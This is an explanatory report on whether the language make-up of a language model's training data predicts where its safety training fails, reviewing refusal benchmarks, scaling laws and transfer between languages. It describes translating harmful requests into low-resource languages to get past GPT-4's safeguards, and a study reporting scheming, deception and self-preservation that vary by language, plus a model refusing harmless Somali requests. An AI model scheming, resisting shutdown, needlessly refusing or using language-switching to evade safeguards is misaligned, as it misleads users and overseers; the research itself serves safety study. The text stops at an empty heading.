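# Predicting where a language model's safety training fails from the make-up of its training data

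## Training data, safety training and the safety gap

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and by far the largest, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is off, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the right token more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts, programming and foreign languages as by-products of learning to predict better. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model built partly for Korean, gives a pretraining total of about 12.5 trillion tokens.

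Pretraining does little to make a model refuse harmful requests, because web text includes answers to them. Refusal comes mostly from safety training, a later and much smaller stage. Developers train the model on requests with acceptable answers, or on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, to make answers like the better one more likely. Some developers train a second model to score answers and use its scores to train the first. Others train the model directly on the pairs.

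People can write to the finished model in any language it learned in training, including languages that its safety training hardly covered. Its refusals only sometimes carry over to those languages. If the make-up of the training data determines when they do, a developer could predict before release where the safety training will fail.

### Why English dominates both stages

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. English accounts for 42.1% of its pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Arabic has 4.1% of speakers and 0.7% of pages, while German has 1.6% of speakers and 5.7% of pages, so a language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text it has online. One reason is that many people don't write their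 own language on the web. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability, attributes Tagalog's 0.010% share of Common Crawl to a Philippine internet that runs largely in English. The crawling process adds to the imbalance, and Common Crawl (2024) has acknowledged that its data has always leaned towards English.

Safety training data is even more heavily English. Developers recruited annotators and built feedback datasets and test suites mainly for English, and later projects reuse them. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used open datasets of preferred and rejected answers and found most of them 96 to 99% English. The exception had about 12% non-English samples, mainly French and German. Two of the five are general-purpose, two are aimed at helpfulness and one consists entirely of coding tasks. Automated labelling marked 95 to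 98% of their samples as safe, so harmful requests in other languages are very rare. If 4% of a dataset's samples were non-English and 5% were unsafe, and the two properties were independent, about one sample in 500 would be both.

The leading companies keep their preference data private, and it may well be broader, but their documentation gives little reason to assume so. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of them supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes the usual result as a model that learned many languages in pretraining but learned what to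 refuse mostly from English.

### Data share and token count

There are two obvious ways to say how much of a language a model has seen. Write D_L for the number of pretraining tokens in language L, and D_total for the number in all languages together. The data share of L is then

data share = D_L / D_total

and its token count is simply D_L. The two can come apart badly.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) includes a series of 100-billion-token mixtures with increasing amounts of English. German has 6.6 billion tokens (6.6%) when there is no English and 3.4 billion (3.4%) when English makes up half the corpus. Its share and token count fall together because the total is fixed. In a corpus the size of Motif 3's, the same 3.4 billion German tokens would make up only about 0.03%. The share should matter more if languages compete for a model's capacity,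 and the token count should matter more if the result depends on how much the model trains on each language.

Token counts depend on how a model splits up text. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers compared in its report. Languages with little text online often need more tokens per word, so a raw count can overstate how much text they have.

### Refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings

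The refusal rate R_L is the fraction of harmful requests in language L that a model declines. The safety gap compares it with English:

safety gap = 1 − R_L / R_English

A gap of 0 means that the model refuses as often in L as in English, and a gap of 1 means that it never refuses in L at all. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, introduced this measure (under the name Refusal Centroid Drift) with a benchmark of harmful requests in four West African languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The formula turns those rates into gaps of 0.39, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.61. (Faruna's own table has 0.35 to 0.55, which are plain differences between the rates.)

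These figures are limited evidence. They come from one model and 14 requests per language, so a single answer changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The software detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also direct, while many of those in other languages were framed in terms of folklore or history, and this difference may explain some of the gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a larger testing exercise that relied on human annotators, found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the difference varied with the type of harm.

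The measure also has a problem that better testing won't remove, which is that a model may fail to refuse a harmful request only because it didn't understand it. Researchers increasingly separate these failures to understand from both refusals and harmful answers. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) sorted answers as accepted, rejected or unclear, and the automated judge in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) labels answers "invalid" if they are irrelevant or not natural sentences. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent earns no credit for doing so.

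Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in English, refuses 95 and answers the other five harmfully. In another language it refuses 40, answers 30 harmfully and misunderstands 30. The safety gap, which compares refusal rates, is 1 − 40/95, or 0.58. The unsafe response rate in the second language, the fraction of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, is 30%.

The model lost 55 refusals, more than half its total, but harmful answers rose by only 25 because the other 30 requests ended in confusion. A reader who sees only the first number will therefore overestimate how much safety was lost. The second number alone shows that the model gives no harmful answer 70% of the time, but readers may not notice that in nearly half of those cases the model failed to answer competently rather than refused.

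A model's poor grasp of a language prevents harmful answers only until that grasp improves. If the developer improved only the model's understanding of the language, and the 30 misunderstood requests then split between refusals and harmful answers in the same proportion as the rest, the model would give more harmful answers than before.

| | English | Other language | Other language, better understood |
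|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95 | 40 | 57 |
| Answered harmfully | 5 | 30 | 43 |
| Not understood | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Safety gap | 0 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Unsafe response rate | 5% | 30% | 43% |

The same change in the training data can narrow the safety gap while making the model give more harmful answers, so a forecaster has to decide whether to predict the size of the gap or how often the model answers harmfully.

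Something similar shows up in real models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models that could fetch web pages, pairing each harmful request with a link to a page that would help with it. In the four smallest models, harmful answers after fetching the page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. This drop accompanied a rise in unusable answers, from 8.2% to 22.0%, and not a rise in refusals, which stayed near 25%. In a separate check, the same models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, compared with 10.0% to 48.4% in the other four languages.

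The formula gives these small models a safety gap close to zero because they refuse about as rarely in English as in other languages. The gap measures loss relative to English, so it doesn't show that the English baseline was poor. The four commercial models in the study understood far more, and their harmful answers rose from 46.5% to 60.7%. An automated judge sorted the non-harmful answers and no human checked its labels, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the comprehension results show the same pattern.

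The three outcomes can also overlap, though using three categories is still much better than using two. A model can refuse in its first sentence and then supply the useful details anyway, which is why the judges in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) answer two yes-or-no questions, one about refusal and one about harmful help.

### Resource tiers and unpublished mixtures

Most studies sort languages into resource tiers, often by share of Common Crawl, instead of working with data shares directly. In the version Kanepajs and colleagues follow, a high-resource language has more than 1% of the corpus, a medium-resource language has 0.1 to 1%, and a low-resource language has less than 0.1%.

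The cutoffs between tiers are rough. Czech (1.15%) and Indonesian (1.10%) count as high-resource by the shares in *M-GATE*, while Korean (0.84%) and Arabic (0.65%) do not, yet the benchmark's own scheme places Korean and Arabic in the top tier and the other two below them. The low tier runs from just under 0.1% down to languages like Maltese at 0.003%, more than a thirtyfold range, so an average over that tier could easily hide a sudden drop in safety within it. Other researchers set the cutoffs by token count. In *EuroAlpaca* (2026), a set of training instructions in 50 European languages and regional varieties, "high" means at least 5 billion tokens of clean text and "low" means fewer than 100 million. Mustafa and Wu point out that "low-resource" can also refer to a lack of tests or of research institutions. The term doesn't necessarily mean few speakers, since researchers commonly apply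 it to Bengali, which has around 230 million native speakers.

Common Crawl uses software to detect the main language of each web page, so its language percentages count pages, regardless of their length. Developers also filter, reweight and supplement the crawl before they train on it, so the percentages in a model's training data may differ.

Researchers still use the tiers because they rarely have anything better. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. They found that 37 releases met the standard for reporting the size of the training data, but only two met it for reporting the breakdown by language. Meta's Llama 2 received credit for its language breakdown, but Llama 3.1 did not. The standard is strict, and a developer can fail it while still publishing something useful. But the audit covered only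 releases with public weights, not the closed commercial models that most people use. Until developers publish more, a forecaster must either estimate the training mixture from outside or use the public web as a proxy.

### How little safety research looks beyond English

Safety tests are as skewed toward English as the training data. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. Of the rest, 169 covered only English and 49 covered at least one other language. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

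The review describes a gap between English-only papers and papers on other languages that is widening in absolute numbers. English-only papers led by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024 (118 to 35). Papers on other languages still made up 23% of the 2024 total, about the same as in 2023 and more than in 2020, though the early years contain too few papers for the trend to mean much. The search covered only one family of venues and only abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", so the counts are based on a sample of the field. Coverage is thinner still for low-resource languages, where forecasts would be most useful. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed focus on these languages.

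Researchers have too few measurements to choose between four explanations of the safety gap. The simplest is that a model behaves less safely in languages that make up a smaller share of its pretraining text. A second is that safety depends on token counts and cross-lingual transfer (the carrying over of something learned in one language to another), so a model may still behave safely in a language with a tiny share if that language has enough text of its own or close relatives that do. Other researchers blame safety training, which can leave a model able to recognise a harmful request in Swahili without having learned to refuse it in that language. Finally, much of the gap may come from differences in how developers build their models and from bad translations, unreliable judges and misunderstood requests in the tests.

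## The view that data share predicts safety

The simplest explanation is that a model is safer in languages that make up more of its training data. The argument is that a model can refuse a request for being harmful only if it recognises the harm, which requires understanding the request and often knowing something the request leaves unsaid. The model learns to understand a language from pretraining text, which is scarce for a language with a small share of the data. If the model doesn't understand a request, better safety training won't help much, because that training teaches it to refuse requests it recognises as harmful.

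This argument explains lost refusals better than it explains harmful answers. A model that can't understand a request may fail to refuse it, but it can't help with it either. Harmful answers become more common only if the model loses the ability to recognise harm before it loses the ability to answer.

That is plausible, because spotting harm can take more knowledge than answering. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT on 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages. The hardest kind involved no open violence, but the model had to know, for example, that antifreeze is a dangerous way to keep warm. (A wrong answer counted as unsafe, so this category partly measures comprehension itself.)

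Some direct evidence also supports the link between comprehension and safety. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) gives a rank correlation of −0.70 between models' general accuracy in a language and their rate of unsafe answers. A value of −1 would mean that higher accuracy always went with fewer unsafe answers. The pattern didn't hold for every model, since Anthropic's Sonnet was less safe in English than in most of the other languages. The correlation also doesn't show how much of a model's accuracy in a language comes from that language's share of the training data.

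### The studies of 2023

The early evidence for this view came from three studies from 2023. Wang and colleagues built XSafety, a benchmark of 2,800 items that professional translators checked in each language, and tested four models on it. All four gave unsafe answers more often in every other language they supported than in English. ChatGPT's answers were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% of the time on average in the other nine languages. For Vicuna, an early open model, the rate was 6.0% in English and 81.6% in Bengali.

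OpenAI never published ChatGPT's language mixture, so Wang and colleagues used that of its predecessor GPT-3 as a stand-in.

| Language | Share of GPT-3's pretraining data | ChatGPT's unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.65% | 1.0% |
| French | 1.82% | 13.7% |
| German | 1.47% | 14.7% |
| Spanish | 0.77% | 8.5% |
| Russian | 0.19% | 12.5% |
| Japanese | 0.11% | 21.0% |
| Chinese | 0.10% | 8.1% |
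| Arabic | 0.03% | 9.2% |
| Hindi | 0.01% | 18.3% |
| Bengali | under 0.01% | 37.4% |

The languages at the two ends of the table fit the view well, but those in the middle don't. French had 18 times as large a share of the training data as Chinese, but a higher rate of unsafe answers. The rank correlation between share and unsafe answers is −0.49 for all ten languages and −0.30 without English, which is weak for nine data points. Much of the apparent trend therefore comes from the difference between English and the other languages.

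Meta's LLaMA-2 is a better test because the language shares of its pretraining data are known. Chinese and Russian each made up 0.13%, yet the model answered unsafely 26.5% of the time in Chinese and 17.7% in Russian. The automated judge doesn't seem to be responsible for the difference, since human annotators who labelled answers in five of the categories also found more of them unsafe in Chinese (40.3%) than in Russian (27.3%).

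Wang and colleagues also told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. On three difficult categories, this cut unsafe answers in four languages from an average of 16.8% to 9.7%, and in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%. The instruction added no Russian training data. ChatGPT must already have understood many of the Russian requests well enough to recognize the harm, so a lack of data can't have been the whole problem.

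The other two studies looked at languages with much less text. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 papers. Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called MultiJail and found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

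Those models are long out of date, but the ratio partly persists in newer ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) ran MultiJail's 315 requests on newer open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully 1.4% of the time in the high-resource languages and 4.3% in the low-resource ones. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the rates were 0.0% and 2.2%. These rates depend on the judge, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 figures, but they suggest that a language gap can persist when harmful answers are rare.

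### Four West African languages

Recent tests on African languages seem to support the view most directly. In the results described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most often in Yoruba, followed by Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Faruna points out that this order matches how much text each language has online. Yoruba has the most, Igbo and Hausa have moderate amounts, and Igala, with about two million speakers, appears in no major multilingual benchmark.

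The match is weaker than it looks. A random ordering of the four languages would put Yoruba at the top and Igala at the bottom one time in twelve. Yoruba and Igbo were only five points apart, as were Hausa and Igala, and changing a single answer would move a score by more than that. Faruna's hypothesis is also about how much of each language appears in safety training data, and the same order would support that equally well.

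Relying on English keywords to detect refusals is a further problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the scoring method can matter. Across three models and 50 harmful requests put into low-resource languages, keyword scoring gave a success rate of 96.0%, a scoring model trained for the task gave 62.7%, and a third method gave 2.7%. In a check of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 were translations of the request back into English, which contained no refusal phrase but also gave no help.

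### One language, four models

Somali allows a different kind of test, because researchers have compared several models on the same requests. Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench* pairs 100 harmful English requests with Somali versions verified by a native speaker. In its public results, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97% of the requests in English but only 7% in Somali. Google's Gemma 2 9B also refused 97% in English, and still refused 59% in Somali.

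*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gives a fuller account and reports refusal rates up to three percentage points higher. The difference matches 14 refusals that Dahir labelled by hand because the automated judge did not classify them. Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali to test how well they handled the language.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful answers in Somali | Unclear answers in Somali | On topic for harmless Somali requests |
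|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 6% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 22% |

The drop in refusals from English to Somali ranges from 40 percentage points for Gemma to 93 for Llama. Somali's share of the public web is the same for all four models tested, so it can't predict these differences. The view can only hold if it refers to Somali's share of each model's own training data.

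Gemma may have stayed on topic so much more often than the other models because it trained on more Somali, but nobody can check this without the developers' language breakdowns. Even if it is true, the results for the other three models would be hard to explain by data share. Qwen never stayed on topic in the harmless test, while Aya did 22% of the time, yet Qwen refused five times as many harmful requests as Aya.

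Aya refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. The exact rates are uncertain because Dahir added the harmless requests after seeing the main results and labelled the answers alone. But a difference this large suggests that a model can refuse without recognising any harm. This is a problem for the argument, because a refusal rate would then be a poor guide to what the model understood.

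The table also shows that unclear answers replaced most of the lost refusals. Aya gave fewer harmful answers in Somali (4%) than in English (17%). Dahir judged only nine of the four models' 30 harmful Somali answers to be coherent passages mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which was the most proficient in Somali and also refused the most requests.

### Sixty languages

Comparing many languages within one model is a fairer test of the view, because the model's design stays the same. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and translated them into 59 other languages. They counted the harmful answers from eight open models.

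Apertus v1.5 8B, from a Swiss project to build multilingual models, behaves much as the view predicts. It gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time in English and 0.1% in Chinese and German, but 8.4% in Swahili, 9.0% in Zulu, 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. It refused 33.0% of harmless requests in English, but only 3.1% in Yoruba and none in Hausa. The model seems to become less likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless, in these languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers most often in Zulu, but at rates of only 3.1% and 1.2%.

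Olmo 3.1 32B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained mostly on English, gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time in English, 2.4% in French and about 25% in Greek, Bengali and Albanian. In Georgian, Armenian and Amharic, the rate was only 8% to 10%. One possible reason is that the model learned enough Greek to answer requests but not enough to recognise harmful ones, and too little Amharic to do either. If so, harmful answers would be most common in languages with a moderate amount of training data, and a forecast that assumed the rate keeps rising as data share falls would overestimate it for the languages with the least data.

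The results for Llama 3.3 70B don't fit this view. The model answered harmfully 14.5% of the time in Japanese, one of the largest languages on the web, and 2.9% of the time in Maltese, one of the smallest in Common Crawl. The automated judge that rated these answers was stricter than the two others Neuwinger and colleagues tried, but strictness alone would not reverse the order of the two languages.

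### Scheming and language coverage

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the view from refusals to deception. The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for scheming, which means pretending to go along with instructions while covertly pursuing something else. They ran the tests in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese.

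The researchers used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model plays out a scenario with the model under test over several turns. A second language model then reads the conversation and scores different kinds of bad behaviour from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the scores for five of these: emotional manipulation, self-preservation, self-serving bias, deception of the user, and encouragement of the user's delusions. A model could encourage delusions to please the user as easily as to pursue a hidden aim, so the index covers more than its name suggests.

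Alibaba hasn't published each language's share of this model's training data. Truong and colleagues inferred from reports on related Qwen models, including one for speech recognition, that Chinese and English make up most of it. They put those two in one group and the other four languages in a less covered group. The Chinese and English group averaged 2.07, and the less covered group averaged 2.77, which is 34.2% higher.

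The two averages behind that percentage are both near the bottom of the scale, 0.7 points apart. Because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0, a percentage difference has no natural meaning, and this one doesn't show that the model schemed a third more often.

The result also depends heavily on the self-preservation category. Without it, the averages are 2.33 and 2.75, and the difference falls to 18.0%. The self-preservation scores were 4.4 in Vietnamese, 3.4 in Spanish, 2.6 in Portuguese and exactly 1.0 in the other three languages, including Arabic, which belongs to the less covered group. These scores could come from as few as five conversations per language.

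The statistical test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Truong and colleagues shuffled the 30 scores (six languages times five categories) between the two groups and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or 4% counting differences in either direction. The test treats each language's five scores as independent, but something unusual about the Vietnamese translations, for example, could affect all five Vietnamese scores. The study effectively compares six languages, and there are only 15 ways to divide six languages into groups of two and four, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in 15, or 6.7%.

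Even if the difference is real, it may not come from pretraining. Truong and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have concentrated on English and Chinese, and that translation may have changed the scenarios. They had language instructors check only ten translated samples, all in Chinese or Spanish. The four languages other than English and Chinese are also large. Spanish has much more text online than Arabic, yet the averages for the two were almost identical (2.634 and 2.638). The study is a reason to test for deception in more languages, but it's weak evidence that data share drives it.

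### The missing experiment

The main weakness of all this evidence is that it consists of correlations across released models. A language with a small pretraining share usually also has less safety training data, less reliable translations and weaker automated judges. Any of these could be the reason a model refuses less in that language.

To test this view directly, researchers would pretrain the same model several times, changing only the share of the corpus in one language, and give every copy identical safety training. They would then count refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings in that language. If the view is right, the copies trained on less of the language should be less safe in it.

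Searches have found no such experiment, and in October 2026 *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* still called for controlled comparisons of pretraining and safety training coverage. The materials for the experiment are available, though. The developers of BLOOM and Salamandra, two multilingual models, have published the language proportions of their training data, and the developers of Apertus and Olmo have released the data itself. Truong and colleagues didn't use models with published proportions because most have context windows too short for Petri's long conversations. A short context window wouldn't matter for a refusal test, in which a request is often a single sentence.

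Testing this view might not require pretraining a model from scratch. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, using either ordinary web text or a safety-related corpus, and then put the resulting models through the same later training. The choice of text affected how well refusals survived that training, and most of the effect remained when the model saw the safety corpus only once. Researchers could repeat the experiment with Somali or Yoruba text in place of the safety corpus.

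*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the pretrained model fixed and changes the language of its safety training. In 11 runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each using a single language, English training led to the fewest harmful answers across languages, and French also did well. Refusal may be easier to teach in a language the model already handles well, which would fit the view that data share predicts safety, but these runs can't show what would happen if the model had been pretrained on less French.

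The nearest thing to the missing experiment is in Neuwinger and colleagues' work. They took models that had been through pretraining only and trained them on safety data from a common source. The rates of harmful answers on MultiJail afterwards were:

| Pretrained model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
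| Olmo 3 7B | 0.6% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 4.4% |

Apertus and Olmo differ as the view predicts. Apertus, the multilingual model, was about as safe in other languages as in English, while Olmo, which is mostly English, was clearly less safe in other languages. However, Olmo did no worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The models also differ in much more than their language mixtures. The safety data covered 44 languages, including eight of the nine non-English languages in MultiJail, so the comparison can't show what a small pretraining share does when safety training is only in English.

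Sixteen of the 60 HarmBench languages were missing from that safety data. After Neuwinger and colleagues gave the finished, instruction-following version of Apertus 8B the new safety training, harmful answers fell to 2.1% or less in 14 of these 16 languages, but remained at 6.9% in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu. Maltese, one of the 14, had a rate of 1.0%, so refusals carried over to it despite its tiny share of the web.

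## The view that token counts and transfer predict it better

The same share of training data can represent very different amounts of text. A 0.1% share is 0.3 billion tokens in a corpus of 300 billion, but 15 billion tokens, or 50 times as much, in a corpus of 15 trillion. A forecast based on share alone would be the same in both cases.

The second view is that a model's safety in a language depends on that language's token count and on what the model can carry over from other languages. Its predictions differ from the first view's in two testable ways. If a developer adds a trillion tokens of English to a corpus and leaves the Swahili text alone, Swahili's share falls, so the first view predicts that the model will become less safe in Swahili, while the second doesn't. The second view also predicts that two languages with equally little text will differ in safety if only one of them has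 a large, similar language in the corpus.

Most of the evidence is about how well models learn languages, and only some is about how safely they behave. Researchers usually measure learning by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss.

### Separating share from count

The clearest test of share against token count is in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. The researchers trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages, and raised the proportion of English step by step in two series of runs. The fixed-total runs used the 100-billion-token mixtures described earlier, so more English meant less of the other languages. The added-English runs kept the other 29 languages at about 90 billion tokens combined and added English to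 that, for a total of up to about 225 billion.

At each step, a language has the same share in both series but a different token count. These are the figures for Swahili:

| English share | Swahili share in both series | Swahili tokens, fixed-total runs | Swahili tokens, added-English runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 0.90 billion | 1.00 billion |
| 40% | 0.7% | 0.67 billion | 1.00 billion |
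| 60% | 0.4% | 0.43 billion | 1.00 billion |

In the fixed-total runs, average loss in the non-English languages hardly changed until English reached about 40% of the corpus, then rose. In the added-English runs, it stayed about level up to 60%. The non-English shares fell equally in both series, so a falling share alone can't cause the increase in loss.

This doesn't prove that a language's own token count is all that matters. At 60% English, the added-English models had trained on more than twice as many tokens in total as the fixed-total models, and most of the extra text was English. If English helps a model learn other languages, that help could have hidden some harm from crowding. The fixed-total runs also suggest that something besides the count matters. Going from no English to 40% English cut the Swahili text by 40% and the text in other languages by a similar proportion on average,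 yet average loss barely changed.

There are two more reasons for caution. Non-English scores on reading and reasoning benchmarks didn't fall in either series, perhaps because models this small do too poorly on them for a difference to show. The models also had no safety training, so nobody knows whether refusals would have changed with the loss.

### Same share, same count, different neighbours

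In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same size on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. The rest of one model's data was Spanish (49.5% of the total) and Japanese (0.5%), and the other model had those two amounts swapped. The model with more Japanese predicted Chinese text much better. Neither the share of Chinese nor its token count can explain this, because both were the same for the two models. Japanese and Spanish are both in different language families from Chinese, but written Japanese shares a lot of vocabulary with Chinese.

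A model can even improve in a language that its developers left out of the training data. In another experiment, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* excluded English from a corpus of more than 1,800 languages and varied the balance between the larger languages and the very small ones. The more text the larger languages had, the better the model predicted English. The researchers attribute this to languages like German and French, which are close to English. Some of the effect may come from stray English on German and French web pages, which is hard to filter out completely. The loss on English changed even though its nominal share and token count were zero throughout.

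### Effective exposure

If text in other languages helps, a forecaster needs a way to add it up. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, offer one, based on 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It is a scaling law, meaning a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a given target language,

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

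N is the number of parameters in the model. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more useful text. The researchers fitted E, A, B, α and β to the results of the training runs.

Older scaling laws have the same form but use a plain token count in the third term. Longpre and colleagues replaced it with D_eff, the effective exposure:

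D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i S(D_i) + τ_other S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, including repeats. Each D_i is the number of tokens in one other language, and its transfer weight τ_i is the value of one of those tokens relative to a token in the target language. A weight of 0.1 means that ten tokens of the other language help as much as one token of the target language. D_other is the number of tokens in all the remaining text, which gets a single weight. In their main tests, Longpre and colleagues gave three languages their own weights.

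S is a discount for repetition. Developers often put a small language's text through training several times, and each pass teaches the model less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens available, then

S(D) = D, when D is at most U

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], when D is larger than U

The formula counts the first pass in full, and λ sets how quickly repeated text loses value after that. For a language with 1 billion unique tokens and an invented λ of 0.5, four passes come to 4 billion tokens, but the formula counts them as 2.55 billion. The discounted total cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), which is 3 billion here, however often the developer repeats the text.

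That ceiling matters most for low-resource languages. Swahili has 770 million unique tokens in the corpus that Longpre and colleagues used, compared with 2.8 trillion for English. Share of the training data may also matter here, since there is some evidence that more repetition does not help at all below a critical share.

### How well the formula predicts

Longpre and colleagues checked their formula on training runs they had left out when fitting it. They report R², the fraction of the variation in loss that a formula accounts for. A value of 1 means the formula predicts perfectly, and a value below 0 means it predicts worse than guessing the average every time.

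| What the formula takes into account | R² on unseen language mixtures | R² on unseen model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Target language's tokens only | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Plus all other tokens, with one weight | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Plus separate weights for three languages | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Older law based on the language family's share | 0.70 | −0.65 |

The improvement in predictions for unseen model sizes, including the largest, came mainly from counting other languages' text at all. For new mixtures, it came mainly from giving those languages separate transfer weights, which raised R² from 0.66 to 0.82. Adding their text as a single total had raised it by only 0.02.

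The older law in the last row uses the combined share of all the languages in the target's family. On unseen mixtures, it predicted slightly better than the target language's token count alone, so these results don't show that token count alone is a better predictor than share. Most of the improvement on unseen mixtures came from accounting for transfer, which the older law did to a small extent by grouping related languages.

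A language's token count is its share multiplied by the size of the corpus, so a forecaster who knows the corpus size can work out one from the other. Cao and colleagues' proposed formula multiplies each share by a transfer weight and includes the total number of tokens separately. Shares are unreliable for comparing models when the forecaster doesn't know how large their corpora were.

The fit may be worse for the languages that matter most to a safety forecast. The R² values are averages over eight languages, only two of which, Hindi and Swahili, had little text. The unseen mixtures also combined languages that the formula had already been fitted to alone, in pairs, or in one very broad mixture. Nobody tested it on a language for which it had no data. Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in training, because this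 worked better than the alternatives they tried. A transfer weight therefore isn't a pure measure of how closely two languages are related.

### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues studied this more directly by comparing models trained on one language with models trained on an even mix of two. They counted how many tokens the two-language model needed to match the loss that the single-language model reached after 42 billion tokens. If it needed exactly twice as many, it had seen the same amount of the target language, so the other language had neither helped nor hurt, and the transfer score is 0. The score is positive if the other language helped and negative if it hurt.

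Pairs of languages that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Sharing a script probably helps because such languages often have whole words or word fragments in common, so the same tokens appear in both. Belonging to the same language family also helped, but less. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16.

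A forecaster can't assume that Nepali helps Hindi as much as Hindi helps Nepali. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was close to zero (−0.11), although languages with the same script and family, such as French and Spanish, tended to help each other about equally. The researchers measured only 80 or 90 of the more than 1,400 scores directly and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

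The comparison favored the single-language model, which may explain why both averages are negative even though this view depends on positive transfer between languages. The single-language model had 42 billion tokens to learn from, far more than most low-resource languages have, and the two-language model had to fit both languages into the same 2 billion parameters. Interference was weaker in larger models.

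Other runs, with 4 to 50 languages, suggest that competition and transfer between languages occur together. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much total text to keep the same loss in each language. Each language therefore needs about 32% less text, but the model needs more capacity to cover them all. The share view is right that languages compete for capacity, at least in small models.

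### A worked example

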